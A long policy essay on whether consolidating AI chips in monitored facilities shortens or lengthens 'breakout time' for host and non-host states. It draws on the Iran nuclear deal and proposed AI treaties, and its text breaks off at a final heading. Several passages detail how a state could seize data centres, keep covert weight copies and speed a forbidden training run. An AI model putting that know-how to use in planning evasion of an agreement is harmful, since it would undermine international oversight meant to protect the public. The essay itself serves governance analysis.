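# Whether consolidating AI chips shortens or lengthens breakout time for host and non-host states

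## Breakout time and the ways of holding chips

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a state would need to obtain what an agreement forbids once it began to break that agreement. Writers on AI governance now apply the term to the training of advanced AI systems. Such training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which inspectors can count, so several proposed agreements would control AI by controlling chips. Many of these proposals involve consolidation, in which states would declare nearly all large groups of AI chips or move them into a limited number of monitored facilities.

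Consolidating AI chips under inspection makes them easier to watch and easier for other states to switch off or destroy, but also easier to seize. A host state, meaning the state where a facility is located, could expel the inspectors, take over a large stock of chips that already has power, cooling and network cables, and begin a forbidden training run. A state whose chips are spread across many sites and owners would first have to collect them. Consolidation might therefore shorten breakout time, at least for host states. Whether this makes matters worse overall depends on how much sooner other states would notice a breakout and how much faster they could act.

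### The nuclear original

The slow step in building a nuclear bomb is usually producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion. "Breakout" therefore commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough of this material for one bomb, which is how the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* defines it. Iran's possible route to a bomb uses uranium. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and a weapon about 90 percent. The time needed to enrich uranium to weapons grade depends on the capacity of the centrifuges, the amount of uranium gas in stock, and how enriched that stock already is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*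 (2026).

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany to limit all of these quantities in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was meant to extend Iran's breakout time from 2–3 months to a year, according to Reuters (2026). The White House gave the same figures in a fact sheet on the framework for the deal, and said the one-year breakout time would last for at least a decade. Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. It would keep 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. The surplus centrifuges would go into storage under international monitoring.

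American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year, and the limits were set to meet that target, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The negotiators could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges.

Iran's breakout time shrank again after the deal began to fail. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, and from July 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran exceeding the deal's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). In March 2022 an American official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week". The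 next month American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, and a second round of strikes began in February 2026. The deal is effectively no longer in force, and the present state of Iran's programme is unclear. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

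Iran's breakout time went from a few months to a year and then down to a week, within about a decade. For some three years Iran was roughly a week away from having enough material for a bomb, yet American intelligence still assessed in 2025 that it was not building one. The Arms Control Association warns that breakout time measures a state's capacity, not its intentions.

In calculating the one-year estimate, American officials also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, which were under inspection. The Congressional Research Service points out that the estimate therefore did not fully measure Iran's potential, and that the US government had thought Iran more likely to use covert plants. According to Defense One, a programme confined to secret sites would have taken much longer. A state that wants to break out can thus seize the inspected stock, which is fast but conspicuous, or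 build in secret, which is slow but hard to detect. With AI, a host state can likewise take over a declared data centre, and any state with chips that monitors do not know about can try a covert project, a forbidden AI effort run on those chips.

Knowledge complicated the Iranian case too, because Iran could hardly give it up the way it could give up machines and uranium. State Department officials judged that even a full return to the nuclear deal would have left Iran's breakout time below one year, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges.

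### Training runs, FLOP and chips

An AI model consists largely of a very big set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. A training run is this process from start to finish. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Dividing that total by the chips' combined speed, in operations per second, gives roughly the time the run takes.

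Chip speed is usually measured against the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A stock of chips from any maker with the combined capacity of a thousand H100s counts as a thousand H100-equivalents. H100s run about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, and training runs reach only part of the chips' peak speed, so estimates of training time state both the number format and the share of peak speed.

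*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with approval and monitoring. The four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the proposed limit.

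How fast a state could cross that line depends on how many chips it holds. MIRI's commentary on the draft gives the example of 16 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about three hours. A real cluster of that size would be less efficient on so small a job, but the difference in time explains why people concerned about breakout worry about large stocks of chips in one place.

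The FLOP count is an imperfect measure of danger because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms and data keep raising the capability that a run of a given size produces. Iran's centrifuge experience poses a similar problem. An agreement can hold the number of chips constant and still become less effective as researchers learn more.

For AI, breakout time runs from a state's first forbidden act to the end of the training run. Nuclear breakout time similarly ends when a state has enough material for a weapon, and doesn't include building the weapon. In 2015, American intelligence expected that step to take Iran about a year, mostly in parallel with enrichment. Putting a trained model to use is probably quicker than building a weapon, since the chips that trained the model can also run it.

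### The response margin

Breakout time has three parts:

**breakout time = time to take control + time to assemble + time to train**

Taking control means getting command of the chips, physically and technically, from whoever holds them: private companies, inspectors, or a foreign owner with a remote switch. Assembling means joining enough of them into one working cluster, with electricity, cooling and fast links. Training is the run itself. On the other side stand the states that want to prevent it:

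**response time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act**

Both clocks start at the first forbidden act, and the difference between them is the response margin:

**response margin = breakout time − response time**

If the margin is positive, the other states can stop the run before it finishes. If it is negative, they come too late.

The nuclear debate made much the same comparison, between breakout time and the time needed to detect and prevent a breakout. In *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, the Bipartisan Policy Center treats a breakout time of one year as long enough, mainly on the evidence that the United States felt comfortable with it. That is fairly thin evidence for a number so central to the deal, and it suggests that any figure for AI will also depend partly on politics.

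A hypothetical example shows why the whole subtraction matters. In the first version, a state's AI chips are spread over a few hundred sites with many owners and only loose monitoring. In the second, nearly all the chips are in three declared facilities with inspectors on site. All figures are in days.

| | Dispersed chips | Consolidated chips |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | 60 | 5 |
| Assemble | 90 | 15 |
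| Train | 150 | 40 |
| **Breakout time** | **300** | **60** |
| Detect | 240 | 2 |
| Decide | 30 | 30 |
| Act | 60 | 4 |
| **Response time** | **330** | **36** |
| **Response margin** | **−30** | **+24** |

The state with dispersed chips trains more slowly because it never collects as many. Consolidation cuts its breakout time by four-fifths, but it also lets other states arrive 24 days before breakout instead of a month after, because they learn of the seizure within two days and know which three buildings to shut down.

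The result is fragile, though. If the other governments argue for 60 days instead of 30, the consolidated margin falls from +24 days to −6. The dispersed margin also shrinks by 30 days, but that is only a tenth of the dispersed breakout time, compared with half of the consolidated one, so political delay does more damage when breakout is fast. The consolidated margin would also be negative if detection took a month instead of two days, perhaps because the host deceived the inspectors. The example shows only that a shorter breakout time can come with a better margin. Whether it does in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between hosts.

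### A target of two to three years

A proposal made in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base a pause in AI development on breakout time. It would set the permitted level of AI far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from one to the other. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human researchers, or that can help people carry out biological attacks on humans. Most plans for a pause instead set a fixed ceiling, such as a maximum size of training run or a list of forbidden abilities.

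The main reason for requiring such a long breakout time is that AI speeds up its own development. A more capable model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium doesn't speed up enriching the next. The last fifth of the way to dangerous AI should therefore go faster than the fifth before it, and a ceiling that looks safely below the danger level might leave a cheater only a short time away from it. The same feedback makes forecasts unreliable. The proposal calls for a real breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. It favors aiming for three years, since falling short could still leave one year, whereas falling short of a one-year target could leave only four months.

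As with Iran, negotiators could trade the limits against each other. A pause that permits a stronger model but allows each owner fewer chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips per owner. The ceiling on model capability could also be lowered later, for instance if somebody leaked a better training method. It would have to start low. In September 2026 the author estimated that self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current pace, and concluded that companies should destroy the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6.

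The author calls the one-year threshold somewhat arbitrary, and nobody has derived the extra year or two, which is a safety factor, from a model of AI progress. The target period is also longer by definition than a breakout time that ends with one completed run, because it ends at a dangerous capability, which a state might reach only after several runs and much research. While large stocks of chips exist, training would probably take up little of the two to three years, and most of that time would have to come from research that the cheater has yet to do. Capping what each owner may hold also does little to constrain a government that can seize chips from every owner on its territory, and guarding against that requires knowing where the chips are.

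### Who hosts the chips

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which covers consolidation in Article V, would leave most chips in the country where they are now. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It explains that large data centres would stay in place and could remain privately owned, provided that the home government and an international inspectorate monitor them. The chips moved would mainly be those in small groups, whose owners might have to ship them to a larger data centre and then use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

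No group of more than 16 H100-equivalents could remain outside the monitored facilities. This limit follows from the training times given above, since somebody with 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold within days but would need two years to reach the prohibited size. The limit also takes account of cost and privacy. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any private person would exceed it by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since groups below about a hundred chips may already be difficult to find. MIRI leaves open that the inspectorate might lower the limit to eight. It also considers consolidating chips in stages, with ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Staging would match the inspectors' growing abilities but give states more time to hide chips.

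MIRI treats consolidation partly as a stopgap, because the chips now in use lack security features that would let outsiders reliably control them remotely. MIRI expects that features able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. If engineers could build them, chips might not need to be kept in declared locations. Until then, the draft also relies on declared locations to make a party's chips easier for the others to destroy if that party persists in breaking the agreement.

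Under this design the host state is usually also the owner state, meaning the state whose government or companies own the chips. American cloud companies run some data centres abroad, but most of the stock is at home. The Carnegie Endowment put the American share of advanced AI computing clusters at just under 75 percent in May 2025. The United States would therefore be the largest host, and it is also supposed to lead the coalition that enforces the agreement, together with China. Because its big data centres would not move, Washington could already seize much of the stock that it could seize under the agreement, and for the United States Article V would mainly change who monitors the chips.

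"AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, lets one country own chips located in another. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow down AI and verify each other's compliance. They first locate existing chips, and expect to find about 98.5 percent of them. They then move these chips into licensed data centres that the rival's auditors may inspect, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). So far, the plan is similar to MIRI's design.

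The difference lies in where the two powers build data centres after the deal, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critical but sympathetic reading, describes nearly all of America's data centres as being in Mongolia, while *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions only new ones. The two descriptions differ little in practice, because under the plan the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, leaving the older chips as a small share of the total.

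In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that if the deal collapses, both sides would race with far more chips than they had when they signed it, making the race faster and more dangerous. He therefore thinks the new data centres should be destroyed if that happens, to return both sides roughly to where they stood before the deal. Placing the data centres abroad makes this easier and safer. China can easily reach American data centres in Mongolia, and the United States can reach Chinese ones in Canada. A strike on an American data centre in Mongolia also kills no one on American soil, so it is less likely to start a war between the two. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message to continue. Under this arrangement, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction, each power can destroy or switch off the other's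 chips if the other breaks the agreement.

Each power also keeps some chips switched off in cold storage, as a national reserve that its rival cannot reach. According to Forethought, these reserves are split the same way as chips were before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. The total stock in 2040 is split much more evenly, at 35, 20 and 45 percent.

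Mongolia and Canada are thus the hosts, and the owners are an ocean or a continent away. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the two countries as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states with their own interests and bargaining power. The objection seems right, and it can be taken further, because a host government can nationalise the chips on its territory. Mongolia would probably gain little from that alone, since the chips need China's messages to run. But China would both border the site and control the messages, so it may be better placed than anyone to take over the American chips and keep them running, though it neither hosts nor owns them.

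No single state controls pooled compute. In one design, an international organisation would concentrate most of the chips used for advanced AI in one or a few secure facilities, starting with the largest existing data centres and merging them over time. The design is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. Member states would receive quotas of computing time for approved uses. If around 30 percent of them agreed, they could switch chips off remotely, and the militarily strong ones could bomb a facility as a last resort. The facilities would therefore be located far from cities. A more modest variant would pool only the chips of European and other middle powers, so they could build their own frontier models.

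Pooling changes who may lawfully use the chips, but every facility still stands on the territory of a host state. The international design accepts that the host could seize the hardware. Revoking the host's access would not stop it then, so the chips would have to be disabled by their built-in switches or destroyed by missiles. The danger would depend on which state the host is and how much of the world's chip stock the members had agreed to put there.

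Dispersed compute, finally, means AI chips spread over many sites and owners under loose monitoring, which is close to the present situation. According to the estimate in Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. Today's chips are therefore spread among many owners and uninspected sites more than they are scattered in small lots. No state is a host in the strict sense, because there are no consolidated facilities. A government that wanted to break out would have to requisition data centres from its own companies or gather chips quietly, and how far it got would depend on how many chips were already within its borders. The United States would find many and Mongolia very few, whereas under Plan A Mongolia would have most of a superpower's chips on its soil.

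## From a seized stockpile to a finished training run

A host government that takes over a working data centre gets the chips, electricity, cooling and cables, which usually take longest to put together. It may not get the people, files and know-how needed to train a model. Its breakout time depends on how much of that it already has, whether the chips were running when it took them, and how large a training run it wants to finish.

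### What a running facility supplies

Under MIRI's design, most large data centres stay where they are, so a host would usually be seizing a building on its own soil from one of its own companies, with foreign inspectors inside. Soldiers or police could do that within a day, but getting control of the computers may take longer. The operator's administrators hold the passwords and encryption keys, and if they refuse to cooperate, the host has to wipe the servers and reinstall the software, losing the files on them. If the chips have remote off switches, someone abroad may also be able to disable them. No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre from an unwilling operator, so any estimate of how long this step would take is a guess.

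Power and cooling are probably the most valuable part of a seized site, because the largest sites now use as much electricity as a city. The computers at New Carlisle, Indiana, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company statements. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The second-largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts and about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent.

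A host that seizes such a site gets all this in working order, although the power may come from outside the site. Elon Musk's company xAI powers Colossus 2 with gas turbines it placed across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. If a data centre depended on a neighbouring country's gas or grid, its host could seize the chips and still lack secure power.

The network matters because training splits the data or the model across many chips, which have to combine their results after every step. This requires very fast links across the whole cluster. Running a finished model for customers is less demanding because each request uses only a small group of chips. Under an agreement, the monitored facilities would spend most of their time on this kind of permitted use. Facilities built for training before the agreement would still have the right cables, but one built later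 for permitted use only might not, and its host would have to rewire it before using it for training.

The technicians who keep a data centre's power, cooling and servers running live near the site, and many would probably stay at work after a seizure. The engineers who can keep a training run going on hundreds of thousands of chips are much rarer, and they often work for a tenant in another city. Colossus 2, for example, is used by its owner and two other companies, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the older Colossus site nearby, according to the owner's share prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Seizing the building would not bring Anthropic's engineers with it. The American government could still find them within its own borders, whereas Mongolia, as host of American chips under Plan A, could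 not.

An agreement would also erode this expertise. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. After several years of such a ban, many of the specialists would have moved to other work, and a host would have to find them again and give them time to practise.

Software and data are easier to obtain. Much of the basic training software is free, though companies don't release the versions they have tuned for very large clusters. The data for a frontier model includes trillions of words of text and large collections of practice problems. A tenant may store this data elsewhere, but a government could copy it in advance and keep it in a small room.

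The same is true of software, model weights and a list of engineers to call. A careful host would have all of these ready before it acted against the inspectors. Breakout time starts with the first forbidden act, so if the agreement also bans the preparatory research, it starts when that research does, perhaps years before the seizure. Breakout time is then long by this definition, but other states may see only the last few weeks of it.

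### Chips taken from storage

A host that seizes chips from a warehouse doesn't get the power, cooling or network that come with a running facility, so it first has to find or build a powered data hall for the chips. Large stocks could well end up in storage, either as a reserve, as in Plan A, or because an agreement retires surplus chips, as the Iran deal did with centrifuges.

How long it takes to get the seized chips running depends on how much of the data hall is already built. When Epoch AI estimates a data centre's opening date from satellite images, it assumes 150 days between the finished roof and the start of operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a useful comparison because construction there was well advanced when the chips arrived. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy,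 2026) reports that the first chips came in June 2025 and that about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running by December. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents in six months.

Musk's companies have built AI data centres the fastest. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to bring the first cluster of the original Colossus online in Memphis, using the shell of an existing factory, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years to build a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024, then the record for a single site, and 200,000 by February 2025.

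xAI has since beaten its own time. The first cluster of Colossus 2, with about 278,000 H100-equivalents, took 91 days by SpaceX's count. Epoch AI saw land clearing next to the existing building on 28 February 2025 and dates the working cluster to 19 October, nearly eight months later. The 91 days therefore probably cover the installation of equipment and leave out the preparation of the site. The cluster doubled by April 2026 and again by mid-June, to 1.11 million, at a total cost of about $36 billion. From cleared land to a million H100-equivalents took a little under 16 months.

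A state might build faster or slower than these records suggest. Ordinary projects take about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and two to three years in most of the other countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined. Part of that time goes to getting permits and waiting for a grid connection, and a determined government could bypass both. Shortages of electrical equipment would be harder to overcome. xAI could also buy chips, chillers and turbines on the open market, whereas a host that openly breached an agreement might lose its foreign suppliers.

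The host could save time by replacing the servers in an ordinary data centre with the stored chips and using the power already there. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 megawatts, which a large commercial site might have. A million need about 850 megawatts, which very few buildings outside the AI industry could supply. The newest chips also need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack.

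So storage adds perhaps three to six months if a suitable hall is waiting, and well over a year if the host has to build one from scratch. Leaving the chips switched off in their racks with the power connected adds almost no delay, since the host only needs to switch them on. To lengthen breakout time, an agreement has to require moving the chips away from spare power or removing the equipment that would let them use it.

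### How long the run takes

Once the cluster works, a simple formula gives the length of the run:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilization)**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. At 40 percent utilization, 1 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, together perform about 3.96 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days.

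Two targets show how much the size of the training run matters. Run A, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about as large as the largest runs of 2025. Run B, at 10²⁹ FLOP, is 200 times larger and purely illustrative.

| H100-equivalents | Run A (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Run B (10²⁹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146 days | 80 years |
| 1 million | 15 days | 8 years |
| 10 million | 1.5 days | 293 days |
| 200 million | 1.8 hours | 15 days |

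Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these figures, while an inexperienced crew that reached only 20 percent utilization would double them.

Run A is the same size as the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers now publish little about the size of their runs, and the true record is probably higher. Rough guesses, based partly on Anthropic's chip supply, put its Mythos models at 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A million chips would take 29 to 38 days to complete a run of that size.

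By the same formula, Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size could complete Run A in 13 days. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's much smaller Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, which would be enough to complete the run in 58 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar comparison using GPT-4, which OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have trained about 70 models of that size in the same period.

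Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a run the size of Run B (10²⁹ FLOP) would come in late 2028. Nobody would attempt it with a million chips, because anyone who waited a few years for better chips and methods would finish sooner. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth starting. Finishing Run B in 15 days would take 200 million chips, far more than present stocks. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, shipping 200 million would take a hundred quarters.

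For a host with a million chips, Run A is so short that the first two parts of breakout time, taking control and assembling, matter at least as much as the training. For Run B, the training takes far longer than both. Whether a seizure is dangerous depends heavily on which run comes closer to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent, and nobody knows which does. MIRI's own ceiling is far below both runs, and a million chips would pass it in 42 minutes.

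### Why real runs take longer

The formula gives a lower bound, because it assumes that every added chip helps as much as the last and that nothing goes wrong.

Adding chips speeds up training less and less because training happens in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of data, pool their results and adjust the weights, and the next step has to wait for that adjustment. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size a larger batch barely improves the adjustment. If a run needs 200,000 steps and each takes at least five seconds, it lasts at least 11.6 days on any number of chips. Both numbers are invented, but some such limit exists, and it makes the 1.5 days for Run A on 10 million chips unrealistic. Using that many chips would also require linking about ten of today's largest sites over long distances. A host with so many chips would do better to train several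 versions side by side, so that one failure wouldn't end the whole attempt.

Hardware failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each chip, together with its share of the cables and power supplies, failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 26 minutes and a cluster of a million every 2.6 minutes. Engineers deal with this by saving the state of the model at short intervals and keeping spare machines ready. A practised crew loses only minutes to most failures, but a new crew working on machines it has just wiped and restarted could lose days.

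Runs can also fail because developers choose the wrong settings, which they avoid mainly by experimenting at smaller scale first. These experiments use more computing than the final run, which Epoch AI found accounts for only a small fraction of developers' spending on research computing. For the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, the median estimate of that fraction was about 12 percent (range 6 to 24 percent), close to OpenAI's share. If a host needed the same proportion of experiments, Run A would require about eight times the computing in the table, or four months on a million chips.

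That probably overstates the difficulty for the host, which would falsely reassure other states. Company research budgets cover several models at once and many ideas that lead nowhere. A host could skip most of this work if it only wanted to repeat a known recipe, but not if it wanted to go beyond existing models. A pause in AI development would also leave it with no newer recipe to copy.

Post-training follows the main run and consists of further training on worked examples, practice tasks and feedback. Without it, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives and is of little use as an assistant or researcher. Breakout time includes post-training, since it is still training, but excludes the testing and use that follow. Developers have come to rely more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on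 post-training, where additional compute brought better returns.

A host that seizes a million running chips and aims for Run A might need about two months. A reasonable guess is a week to gain control, three weeks to install and test its software, and a month for the run, though the formula gives only 15 days for the run itself. If the chips came from storage and a data hall was ready, the total would be five to eight months. Only the 15-day figure is calculated. The first four weeks have no precedent, and a host that had rehearsed on a smaller cluster might need much less time.

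### The starting model

All these times assume that the host trains from scratch, which it would rarely have to do. MIRI's agreement would let people go on using existing AI, so a facility would probably be running capable models when it was seized, with their weights in the chips' memory. The operator might have encrypted the weights or might delete them in time. But a model with a trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government or company that had promised to destroy its weights could keep a copy, and inspectors would have little hope of finding it. This is a weakness of any plan that relies on destroying weights, including the September 2026 proposal for a pause.

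A host with no frontier weights could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. In October 2026 GLM-5.3, one of the best of these, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on tests of cyber skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be different for other skills. Published weights cannot be recalled, so an agreement that came into force today would leave every state, host or not, with at least this starting point.

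Starting from an existing model saves the host most of the main run, provided that further training can give the model the capabilities the host wants. Suppose this takes another 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Run A. With a million chips, the training takes three days instead of 15, which hardly changes a breakout time of two months. With 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days instead of 146, so existing weights save more time for a state with fewer chips.

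They are much less useful if the dangerous capability requires a far larger model. Training a model of Run A's size takes half a percent of the computing Run B needs, and even that half percent may not carry over to a model of a different size and design. The host could still use the older model to write code, produce training data and check results.

### AI that speeds up the research

That last use may matter more than the computing saved. The formula omits research, but a host that wants to go beyond the existing frontier has to do a lot of it. If the starting model can do some of that research, the whole attempt will take less time.

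The best measurement of this effect so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

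If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone raises the pace of research to about 1.7 times the baseline, and two years of research would take about 14 months. The safety margin in the September proposal therefore depends on how accurate its guess is about how much the permitted models speed up research.

The figure is shaky, however. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than deciding what to research. Simpler indicators exaggerate the effect. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly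 overstates the real gain in productivity.

A host might also not get the same benefit. Anthropic's progress, before and after it sped up, depended on a growing supply of chips and on staff who had worked together for years, while a host in breach would have a fixed stock of chips and a hastily assembled team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the speed-up may therefore depend on methods that a host could obtain only with the company's help or from its files. An American government could probably get that help and those files, but a small state hosting foreign chips probably couldn't get either.

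However, the estimate is for October 2026, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the following year. If the frontier moves twice as fast as before, a model six months behind is missing what used to be a year's progress. A host with the newest weights would then have a bigger advantage over a state with only open weights than the lag in months suggests.

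AI researchers need chips too, so a host would have to divide its stock between them and the training run. Giving half the chips to research doubles the length of the run. For Run A, that adds two weeks for a holder of a million chips and nearly five months for a holder of 100,000.

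## Reaching the same training run when chips are dispersed

A host that seizes a million running chips might finish Run A in about two months. This matters most if states with dispersed chips would need much longer, but some would not. A government with many large private data centres on its territory can requisition them openly. A government with few chips has to buy, rent or import them first. Either government might also train in secret on chips hidden from monitors, which avoids a confrontation but leaves it with far fewer chips.

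### Requisitioning private data centres

Dispersed chips have many owners, but most of the chips are in large buildings. At the end of 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025), and the largest sites held about 300,000 each, less than 2 percent of the total. Sites have grown since then. A government with a data centre like Colossus 2 within its borders doesn't have to gather chips for Run A, because that site alone could do the computing in 13 days.

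The government would order the company to hand over the site, then stop the customers' work and start its own run. If the company cooperates, the government also gets its engineers, software and encryption keys. Gaining control and installing software, which might take an outside crew four weeks, could then take days, leaving the run, at perhaps a month, as the longest step. If the company refuses, the government faces the same locked servers as a host that seizes an inspected facility. For Run A, private ownership therefore gives other states little extra time, and requisitioning a site from a willing company may be faster than seizing an inspected one.

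Some of the five largest American developers mainly use rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a government would often need cooperation from both the chips' owner and the developer renting them. The US government could put pressure on both. It also has legal tools for getting scarce equipment. The think tank IFP (2025) proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put some orders ahead of others, to send gas turbines and transformers to data centres first. Companies might still fight a takeover in court, which could take longer than taking physical control of the chips.

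Run B would require nearly all the AI chips in the United States. If the country held three-quarters of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, matching its share of advanced clusters that May, it had roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. Working together at 40 percent utilization, these chips would take eight months to complete Run B, and during that time American companies would have almost no chips to run AI for their customers.

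A government could instead buy more chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* uses the Apollo programme as one yardstick. At its peak, the programme took about 0.8 percent of American GDP, a share equal to $244 billion today. At Epoch AI's price of about $45,000 per H100, a year of spending at that level would buy 5.4 million chips. They would take 18 months to complete Run B, not counting the time needed to manufacture them and secure power for them.

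China could also requisition chips, on a smaller scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* reports two independent estimates, one from counting the chips China has obtained and the other from what its AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that stock in one place would finish Run A in 52 days. The whole stock would take almost three years to finish Run B, even if it worked as a single cluster, and chips spread across many cities don't do that by default.

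### Why distance slows a run

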